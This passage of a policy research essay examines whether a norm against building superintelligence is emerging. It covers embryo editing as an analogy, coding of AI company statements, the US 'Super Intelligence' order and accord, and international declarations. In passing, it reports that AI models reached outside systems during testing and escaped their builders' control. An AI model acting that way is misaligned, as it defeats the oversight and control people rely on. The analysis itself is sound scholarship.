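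However, the wording of the rules was already softening. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". China's 2024 guidelines still forbid clinical research on heritable editing but describe conditions under which such research might one day go ahead.

Entrepreneurs then began preparing publicly for that day. In August 2025 Cathy Tie launched Manhattan Project, the first company to announce plans to create gene-edited babies. She told NPR (2025) that it wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics was testing its technology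 on cells in New York by September. A rival, Preventive, is funded by the family office of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and by Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong (KQED).

This openness is evidence against a strong stigma on working towards edited babies. Investors who expected disgrace would hide their involvement, but Armstrong advertised his interest on social media. The openness does less to undermine the norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos, because none of these companies has announced one. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, has said that the company will not bring a baby to term until research shows the method is safe. If he means it, he accepts the norm and disagrees with its defenders mainly about how soon its conditions will be met.

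Others go further and reject the requirement of medical need, which is closer to disputing the norm's validity. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a Berkeley conference in June 2025 at which the biologist Max Berry argued that editing embryos was useful only for enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad, and thought a well-funded team could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. A month earlier, the leaders of three scientific and industry bodies had estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

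Tie's promise to work "in the light" also implies that He Jiankui's offence was secrecy, and that a transparent company could properly do what he did. In the terms used for superintelligence, Tie treats a prohibition as though it were a control norm.

American companies also have legal reasons to wait. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Some restraint is private, though. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the most precise editing methods, prohibits licensees from using its CRISPR technologies to modify the human germline, and so gives up any fees they would have paid for that use.

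Academic restraint may be weakening. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using one of the newer gene-editing methods on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher, told Scientific American that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American laboratories, especially if other scientists accept the work (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). Egli denies that the work opens the way to enhancement, and the team's paper calls clinical use premature.

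The decisive test of the norm against edited pregnancies would come if a company announced one with genuine approvals and informed parents. If the company kept its investors, staff and licences, that would show that the world had objected mostly to He Jiankui's fraud and recklessness. Until then, the norm seems real but less settled than the reaction in 2018 suggested.

### How close this comes to superintelligence

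Of the four historical cases, this one most resembles superintelligence. The people who could break the norm are developers in laboratories, not soldiers or interrogators, and their colleagues are often the first to know. Scientists drew the line before the technology was mature, and most of them said it should not be used yet. Many also feared that a mistake would be irreversible, because edited genes could spread through later generations.

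The differences mostly make a norm against superintelligence harder to enforce. People give up very little by not editing embryos, because couples can usually screen them instead. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States are born to parents for whom screening could not work. Enhancement might create a much larger market, but nobody yet knows how to edit embryos for intelligence. AI companies, by contrast, already earn large sums from increasingly capable systems, and their investors expect them to earn more.

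States also have more at stake in AI. China had made biomedicine a strategic industry and had selected He Jiankui for its leading talent programme, but it could imprison him without losing the industry. A government that shut down its leading AI company would give up much of what it hoped to gain from the technology. If Erickson's finding about valued partners also applies to AI companies, governments will be slow to punish them even where a norm exists. So far, these companies have faced consequences mainly from people outside government, through resignations and lawsuits.

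In one respect, though, cost makes a norm against superintelligence easier to enforce than one against gene-edited babies. Harrington once estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so a small team could do it unnoticed. Training the most advanced AI systems takes enormous data centres, which are harder to hide and few organisations can afford.

Timing is a more serious problem. The Chinese authorities acted after He Jiankui's twins were born, and could still prevent further pregnancies. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, punishing its builders afterwards may be impossible or useless. Sanctions would have to target the fundraising, hiring and research that come before it is built. Companies working on embryo editing do all three openly and have so far faced little more than criticism.

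## Companies that name superintelligence as their goal

Since 2024, several AI companies have publicly said they are trying to build superintelligence, and some have named a laboratory or the whole company after it. Companies preparing to edit embryos have been more reserved, and have not yet announced a pregnancy.

Their statements are justificatory discourse of the kind Tannenwald studied, except that they are public and their authors also want to attract staff, investors and customers. To compare them fairly, a researcher needs a scale with fixed rules. This one has five steps:

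1. **Stated with pride.** The speaker presents superintelligence as an ambition or achievement and gives little or no reason for building it.
2. **Stated with benefits.** The speaker explains what good it will do.
3. **Stated with safety conditions.** The speaker names something that has to come first, or stay true, for building or releasing it to be acceptable.
4. **Defended as an exception or necessity.** The speaker concedes that the work is dangerous, or that people in general should hold back, and explains why the company carries on.
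5. **Denied or renamed.** The speaker says the company is not building superintelligence, or gives the same work a milder name.

A higher score does not always indicate more stigma. The control norm calls for safety conditions from companies, so a company can score 3 without feeling any pressure against building superintelligence. Only a score of 4 or 5 could be evidence of the prohibition norm, and only if the speaker is excusing or renaming the act of building superintelligence.

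Most statements mix several kinds of reason, so each gets the highest number that fits what the speaker says about the company's own work. A general promise to be careful doesn't count as a safety condition. Leaving out the word "superintelligence" counts as renaming only if the substitute sounds milder. Coders should separately record adjectives such as "safe" and "humanist", the argument that someone worse would otherwise build superintelligence, and boasts about pay or valuations. These don't change the number.

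The sample includes only statements about a company's own goal. It excludes forecasts, such as Sam Altman's 2024 remark, which Lockwood quotes in *The Intelligence Age*, that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.

### Ten statements that are fairly easy to code

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and two colleagues announced a company called Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 (Hetzner 2024). The company describes itself as having "one goal and one product". Its founders plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure safety stays ahead. That is a safety condition (3), although the founders judge whether they have met it.

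In January 2025 Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, towards superintelligence. His reasons were faster science and greater abundance (2). He also admitted that the goal sounded like science fiction and "somewhat crazy to even talk about". His embarrassment came from worry that people would laugh at OpenAI rather than blame it.

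That June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. He suggested first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This is a safety condition (3) on spreading superintelligence, but not clearly on building it. In December, he wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade. He was proud of the company's progress and gave hardly any reason for the goal (1).

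Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. A month later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them achieve their goals and be better friends. He also promised rigour about safety and care about which models to release openly, but named no condition (2). In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told its annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. He expected it to help cure diseases and find new sources of energy (2).

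OpenAI's wording changed in 2026. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) used "superintelligence" only for something that "a small handful of companies" might control. OpenAI's own goal was now to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible (5). In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) did not use the word "superintelligence". Its goals were an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth (5).

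Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was blunter in September. He too avoided the word "superintelligence", but he used a similarly strong phrase, "an alien intellect exceeding our own". In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, because he believed it was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He also did not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate the research. This is a defence from necessity (4), because he gave a general reason for restraint while explaining why OpenAI was continuing.

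The last of these statements came from Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 22 November 2026, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI, Wang posted an essay saying that superintelligence was arriving. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, called the situation madness. Wang replied that this path was not inevitable. He defended Meta by pointing to its safety procedures and its decision to delay its Muse model for months. That makes his statement a 3, although the scale has no suitable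 category for someone who publicly doubts the goal his laboratory is named after.

### Two statements that careful coders would score differently

Microsoft announced a superintelligence team on 6 November 2025. Its head, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could control a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he proposed AI that would have limited autonomy and mostly specialise in particular fields, such as medicine or energy. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

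One coder could read these limits as safety conditions and give the statement a 3. Another could point out that a set of specialised systems is not superintelligence in the usual sense, because none of them would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suleyman wrote that his system would not be "designed to beat all humans at all tasks". The second coder would give the statement a 5, because on this reading Suleyman uses the word "superintelligence" but denies trying to build it.

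The table below lists Microsoft as a 3 rather than a 5 because Suleyman also called his project "the superintelligence we're going to build". A 3 means that Microsoft is following the control norm, whereas a 5 would mean that it has declined, at least in words, to do what the prohibition norm forbids.

The other difficult case is *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's long essay for Meta of 10 August 2026. Most of it is about benefits, such as an AI agent that plans baking recipes for his daughter. A coder scoring the essay's main argument would give it a 2.

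Near the end, however, Zuckerberg wrote that once AI systems can improve themselves, any company that doesn't devote substantial computing power to this will "inherently fall behind". A self-improving system with a fraction of the world's computing power might then overtake everyone else combined. His answer to this dilemma was that Meta and like-minded companies should build enough capacity to spend some on self-improvement and still stay competitive, while using most of it to serve people's own goals. That is a defence from necessity, so the essay scores a 4 under the rule of taking the highest number.

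Zuckerberg was proud of the goal of superintelligence but defensive about self-improvement as a way of reaching it. A coder who scores only the stated goal will therefore choose 2, while one who counts self-improvement as part of the bid for superintelligence will choose 4.

| Date | OpenAI | Meta | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | | | Safe Superintelligence: 3 |
| January 2025 | 2 | | |
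| June 2025 | 3 | | |
| July 2025 | | 2 | |
| September 2025 | | | Alibaba: 2 |
| November 2025 | | | Microsoft: 3 (or 5) |
| December 2025 | 1 | | |
| April 2026 | 5 | | |
| June 2026 | 5 | | |
| August 2026 | | 4 (or 2) | |
| September 2026 | 4 | | |
| November 2026 | | 3 | |

To check these codes, two or more people should score the statements independently, without knowing what the researcher hopes to find. They should work from copies with the dates removed, because a coder who expects companies to become more defensive may read defensiveness into the later statements.

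The researcher should then correct for agreement that occurs by chance. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Suppose one coder gives the scores in the table and another differs only on the two disputed statements. They agree on ten of twelve, or 83 percent. Given how often each coder uses each score, they would agree by chance about 23 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23), or about 0.78.

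Researchers often want about 0.8 before they rely on a set of codes, so this would fall just short. One more disagreement would lower it to roughly two thirds. The coders should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rules, and test the new rules on fresh statements, because a retest on the same twelve would mainly show that they remembered their discussion.

### How OpenAI and Meta changed their language

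Differences between companies are weak evidence of a norm, because they may reflect what each company sells. Meta makes consumer apps and devices, so a superintelligence that belongs to each user suits its business. Platformer, a technology newsletter, observed that the policy proposals in Zuckerberg's August essay "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Comparing one company's statements over time avoids some of this problem.

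OpenAI's six statements offer the best comparison. All three from 2026 score higher than any of the three from 2025. If scores were unrelated to year, this would happen one time in twenty. The result is suggestive at most, because the statements aren't independent of one another, Pachocki wrote or co-wrote two of the later ones, and both 5s depend on treating "AGI" as a milder name for superintelligence.

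The 5s would be wrong if OpenAI had switched to a more modest goal, and there is some sign that it has. In autumn 2025 the company wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that by June 2026 OpenAI expected only that AI would do a significant share of the research "in tandem" with people.

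But OpenAI's research was speeding up. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents now handled much of the troubleshooting. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed human help. Pachocki expected AI systems to increasingly drive their own development. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed how it describes its goal more than the goal itself.

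OpenAI's openness about the danger is evidence against reading its new vocabulary as a euphemism like "enhanced interrogation". American officials who avoided the word "torture" also hid what interrogators were doing, whereas Pachocki described machines smarter than people on OpenAI's own website and warned that nobody was prepared for the consequences. Ordinary politics explains the April statement better, because Altman was contrasting OpenAI with companies that would keep superintelligence to themselves, and calling OpenAI's own product superintelligence would have undermined that contrast.

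Pachocki's reasons are more interesting than the missing word. In January 2025 Altman only had to explain why the goal was not absurd. By September 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was explaining why the company pursued research that he did not think the whole field should greatly accelerate. The burden of proof had begun to shift, as it did for nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1950. However, Pachocki was justifying speed and self-improvement, and he wanted slowdowns until companies and governments had agreed on safety standards. This is mainly evidence of a stronger control norm. It would also be evidence of a prohibition norm if he wanted companies to stop until an outside body approved, but he described OpenAI's research as continuing in the meantime.

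Meta's statements also became more defensive. Zuckerberg devoted a few sentences to safety in July 2025 and long sections in August 2026, including one on how humanity could keep control. He remained just as open about the goal. In a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, which the Washington Examiner quotes in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist" but who will have access to it.

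Calling superintelligence inevitable is convenient for a company that wants to build it, because nobody can be at fault for failing to prevent something that is certain to happen. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, according to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*. In Dixon's terms, the claim of inevitability is closest to norm disregard, since the speaker leaves no room for a rule against building superintelligence.

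Wang's essay attacked that claim from inside Meta, calling it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. That assumption is close to a statement of the control norm, so by rejecting it Wang came closer to the prohibition norm than any other speaker in the sample. He still did not say that companies should refrain from building superintelligence, and Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, notes that he did not call for a halt. Meta's spending plans were also moving away from prohibition. Lichtenberg reports that the company raised the bottom of its forecast for 2026 capital spending from 115 billion dollars in January to 135 billion in October, mostly because of AI.

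### Companies missing from the sample

The twelve statements in the table come from people who chose to speak publicly, so the table leaves out any company that, because of stigma, gave up on building superintelligence or pursued it quietly. The sample will therefore make the stigma look weaker than it is.

A company's silence about superintelligence is hard to interpret, though. Microsoft had no superintelligence team before November 2025, but its silence seems to have been contractual. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, explain that its agreement with OpenAI had limited what Suleyman could do. Once the limits eased, Microsoft announced its goal and advertised jobs on the same page.

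Anthropic's choice of words is also ambiguous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has preferred the term "powerful AI" since 2024. He used it to replace "AGI", which he thought carried too much hype and science fiction, and he described a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields. Like Altman in January 2025, he seems to have been avoiding ridicule. A coder might mistake this for renaming because "powerful AI" sounds milder than "superintelligence".

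Official statements also leave out the views of most of the people who do the work, and some researchers at companies that proudly name superintelligence as their goal want the means to slow down. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in 2026 that about 1,337 employees, including senior staff from OpenAI, Meta and Safe Superintelligence, had asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

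A better sample would begin with a list of companies, such as all those that spend more than a certain amount on training AI. The researcher would collect every page on which each company describes its long-term aims, and record "no statement" for any company that has none. Repeating this every six months would show which companies had started or stopped using the word "superintelligence".

Coders would also have to check what each speaker meant by "superintelligence" or "SI". In November 2026 Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX would use "a lot of SI" in future. Giella reads this as superintelligence, but Musk may have meant "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for all AI. If so, the remark does not belong in the sample.

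### How to tell an absent norm from a young one

The simplest reading of the 2025 statements is that building superintelligence carried no stigma. Companies put the goal in their names and job advertisements. Recruiting is especially strong evidence, because skilled researchers have other offers and would tend to avoid an employer whose purpose their friends thought shameful. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Wang's previous company when it put him at the centre of its AI effort, which suggests Meta saw the goal as an attraction.

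The other reading is that a norm was at its earliest stage. Nearly every prohibition began while people openly practised the act it came to forbid, as whalers did before the campaigns of the 1970s, because norm entrepreneurs have no reason to campaign against something that everyone already hides.

A norm could be starting to form even while companies openly pursue superintelligence, but their openness is slight evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies would be as open as they were in 2025 with a probability of 95 percent if no norm were forming and 80 percent if one had just begun to form. Observing this openness would multiply the odds that a norm has begun to form by 80/95, or about 0.84, which lowers them slightly. Even if a norm were at an early stage, that would not show that it will take hold, because campaigns that failed, like the one for temperance,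 had an early stage too.

Later statements can better distinguish the two readings, because each implies different changes. If no norm is forming, companies will probably keep naming superintelligence as their goal and add at most assurances about safety. Their wording will probably follow the market, so a company might drop the word "superintelligence" when it stops impressing investors and bring it back when it impresses them again.

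If a norm against building superintelligence is forming, executives at several competing companies should begin to make excuses for pursuing it, even while the word "superintelligence" still attracts money and staff. New companies should hesitate to name it as their goal. Executives' private messages, when leaks or lawsuits reveal them, should contain similar excuses.

What companies say about their rivals may be the most useful sign of a norm, because an executive who thinks building superintelligence is wrong should object to anyone attempting it. So far, the complaints have been about how rivals build it, and a different approach would satisfy all three of the companies quoted here. Zuckerberg thinks the greatest danger is that leading laboratories will train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Suleyman worries that companies building less safe kinds of superintelligence may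 be able to move faster. The founders of Safe Superintelligence want to insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure.

The record to November 2026 therefore best fits a strengthening control norm. Executives gave more safety conditions and more excuses in 2026 than in 2025, but the excuses were mostly for self-improvement and speed. Wang's essay is the main exception, but a single essay by an executive who still leads the laboratory is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if executives at other companies also began to question whether anyone should build superintelligence, and if Meta reduced its work on superintelligence as well as warning about it.

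## The US government adopts the name "Super Intelligence"

In the autumn of 2026, the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, as executives at OpenAI and Meta were growing more defensive about superintelligence. On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He also published a safety agreement with six companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite their titles, neither document is specifically about superintelligence.

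### A new name for the same technology

Trump had proposed the name a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, where he also opposed international governance of AI. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). He then ran a poll on his social media platform, Truth Social, where 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The order justifies the name by claiming that the latest systems represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

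Agencies must use the new name in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old name, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

The order also uses the existing legal definition of AI for SI, without changing it. Under *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, AI is a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Spam filters and software that recommends films both meet this definition, so the administration's term "Super Intelligence" now covers them, though neither is close to superintelligence.

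Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that the proposal also had to address possible changes to existing laws that refer to AI. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately, but none seems to have become public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the borrowed definition.

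The definition matters for a prohibition norm because, according to Jurkovich, a norm has to specify an act. If Congress defined "super intelligence" as all AI, a later law against building it would forbid even spam filters, so campaigners would need another word. American law would describe what a prohibition would cover if Congress reserved the term for superintelligence in the strict sense. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that Congress will use the term only for models that have reached that level or come close to it.

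### An accord about how to build

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control and audit that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up. The companies agreed on dates in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

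| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
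| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, but it says governments may eventually turn its measures into law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

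Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That nearly describes a norm, since it asserts an obligation that no law imposes. The accord also specifies the actors and what they should do. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during testing, so the companies were promising to prevent something that had already embarrassed them. The accord is good evidence that the companies accept the control norm, at least in words. The reaction to any company that misses a deadline will be better evidence of how seriously they and the government take it.

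The accord offers no support for a prohibition norm. All four layers govern how a company trains or deploys a model. An auditor can report that the controls have failed, and the board committee must then make sure that someone fixes them, but nobody has to ask whether the company should build the model at all. OpenAI and Meta signed the accord after naming superintelligence as their goal.

The public disagreement about the accord was also about how much control is enough. Dario Amodei, who has called for slowing frontier development, told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei evidently wanted stricter rules than Sacks did.

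### Three ways to handle a stigma

Commentators have called the change of name a rebranding, which suggests that the old name had a problem. Rebecca Adler-Nissen's *Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014) is useful for working out whether that problem was a stigma. Adler-Nissen, a political scientist, drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people cope with a discrediting mark, and distinguished three ways in which states respond to one:

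- A state can accept the stigma and try to change. After 1945 West Germany acknowledged the crimes of the Nazi period and worked to show that it had become a different country.
- It can reject the stigma by agreeing that some conduct is shameful but denying that the label fits. In 2000 the other fourteen EU governments cut back diplomatic contacts with Austria because a far-right party had joined its government. Austria replied that it shared their values and had done nothing to deserve this.
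- It can turn the label into a badge. Under Fidel Castro, Cuba treated American hostility as proof of its independence.

A government that accepted a stigma against building superintelligence would admit that the goal was discreditable and restrain its companies. A government that rejected the stigma would say that its companies were building something else. A government that took pride in the label would boast about building superintelligence, partly because its critics objected.

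Trump's order looks most like a badge, because he may well have adopted the name to defy people who call superintelligence dangerous. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, at a time when some people in industry and government wanted a pause in the most advanced AI development (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Trump signed the order hours after discussing AI's risks over lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

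However, a speaker can only reclaim an insult that he recognises as one, and Trump's stated complaint was about the word "artificial". He also offered his followers "superior intelligence" as an alternative, which would make no sense if he were trying to reclaim the word that critics use. He did call people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but he was attacking them for using the old name, regardless of their views on superintelligence.

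The stigma may instead have attached to AI in general, and the administration may have wanted to drop a damaged name. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and a more cheerful name would have suited a White House that wanted companies to project optimism. But the timing is weak evidence, because Trump also renames things that carry no stigma, such as the Gulf of Mexico. Even if this explanation is right, the stigma came from AI systems that had escaped their builders' control, which again points to the control norm.

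The most likely explanation is that the administration felt no stigma about building superintelligence. Officials who thought it disgraceful, or worried that voters and allies did, would be very unlikely to choose almost the same word for everything the government does with AI. The order is evidence against a prohibition norm within the administration, but it is much weaker evidence about other governments or scientists, since a powerful state can ignore a stigma that others feel.

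Trump has since sounded slightly more cautious. On 4 December he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". His call for care fits the control norm.

### Why counting the word fails

Researchers often track attitudes by counting how often a word appears in official texts. This method no longer works for American sources, because the order will raise the count whatever officials think about superintelligence.

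Suppose, hypothetically, that federal agencies mention AI 10,000 times a month and superintelligence, in the strict sense, 20 times. After the order, they use the new name in 70 percent of their references to AI. A search that treats "Super Intelligence", "SI" and "superintelligence" as the same term would then find 7,020 uses a month instead of 20, or 351 times as many, even though no official's views have changed.

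The search finds *S* + *cA* uses, where *S* is the number of strict uses, *A* is the number of references to AI, and *c* is the share of those references that follow the order. If *A* is 10,000, a one-percentage-point rise in compliance would add 100 uses to the count, while a doubling of officials' interest in superintelligence would raise *S* from 20 to 40 and add only 20, so the count now mainly measures how well agencies follow the order.

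Agencies use the name unevenly. Giella found that a State Department page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen AI supply chains, introduces it as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Every official document that names this group will also add to the count of official uses of the term.

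Measures of tone will also mislead, because agencies often write about AI to promote their own programmes. The Energy Department, for example, announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Software that scored the language around the word would register a sudden rise in officials' enthusiasm for superintelligence, and a researcher might conclude that a stigma had disappeared.

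A researcher who scored institutionalization from document titles could make the opposite mistake and record the White House accord as an agreement to restrain superintelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, clarifies that "super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI broadly.

### How to repair the count

The easiest way to tell the two meanings apart is by spelling. The administration writes "Super Intelligence", while the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence". This works fairly well for official documents but badly for news reports and speeches. Giella's article sometimes gives the order's term as "superintelligence", as does the published summary of Dickey's article, and the two spellings sound the same when spoken.

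A more reliable test is to replace the term with "AI" in the legal sense and see whether the sentence keeps its meaning. The Energy Department's sentence does, but "Nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe" changes meaning because the demand would then extend to ordinary software such as spam filters. Two coders should apply the test separately, without seeing the dates, as with the company statements.

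Strict uses are now so rare that a random sample would give the coders too imprecise an estimate. If they read 400 of the 7,020 uses and found three strict ones, their best estimate for the whole month would be about 53. But the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 10 to 150, so strict uses might have halved since the order or risen sevenfold. The coders would do better to search first for passages that also mention losing control of AI or systems smarter than people, read all of those, and sample only the rest.

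The researcher should then report strict uses as a share of all references to AI and superintelligence under any name. In the invented example, this share is 20 in 10,020 both before and after the order, which is correct because attitudes did not change. The share also keeps a general increase in writing about AI from looking like growing concern about superintelligence.

The new name was in use before the order, and *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) explained it a week earlier. Anyone comparing texts from before and after the change should therefore divide them at Trump's UN speech and treat the following weeks, when agencies were still switching, as a separate period.

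Texts that the federal order does not govern are a useful comparison, because the order could not directly cause strict uses of "superintelligence" to become more common in them. They include documents from Congress, other countries and California, where Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies on 30 September to keep saying "artificial intelligence". But the choice between "AI" and "SI" has become a sign of political loyalty, so a Democrat who insists on "AI" may be rejecting Trump's vocabulary without having any view about superintelligence.

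People who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to build it both use the word, so even an accurate count can't distinguish approval from disapproval. For each strict use, the coders should also record whether the speaker thinks companies should refrain from building superintelligence, build it carefully or build it faster. Support for refraining would be evidence of a prohibition norm if it became more common among officials of both parties, especially if it came from officials who had previously favored building superintelligence.

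## Declarations and bills on superintelligence, 2025–2026

While the US administration was renaming AI, campaigners, legislators and other governments were drafting texts about how far AI development should go. The four international texts are a campaign statement from October 2025, two declarations from autumn 2026, and a compact that Britain hopes to negotiate in 2027. Legislators in Washington and London have also introduced bills that would ban superintelligence outright. Judging by the wording of these texts, governments have so far endorsed only the control norm.

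### What the four international texts require

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the shortest of the four. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published it in October 2025. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and remain controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed. They include five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

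The Statement expresses the prohibition norm almost word for word. Its two conditions resemble those that scientists set for gene-edited babies in 2015. A company could not meet them by certifying its own system, because other scientists and the public would have to agree. However, the Statement leaves open who should impose the prohibition and how to establish that a consensus exists. People signed it as individuals, so it is evidence of what norm entrepreneurs want but hardly any evidence of what states accept.

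On 21 September, heads of government and ministers wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an initiative led by Finland and Norway, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

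The Call never mentions superintelligence. A company could build it and still satisfy every request, as long as it published its safety protocols and let outsiders test the system before release. The tests might not cover a system still in training or one the company kept for its own use.

On 9 November, six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They affirmed a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence that is safe, secure, useful, and widely available". They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and to following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The signatories included OpenAI and Microsoft, which had both named superintelligence as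 a goal in 2025. The commitments concern how companies build AI, so signing did not require either company to give up that goal.

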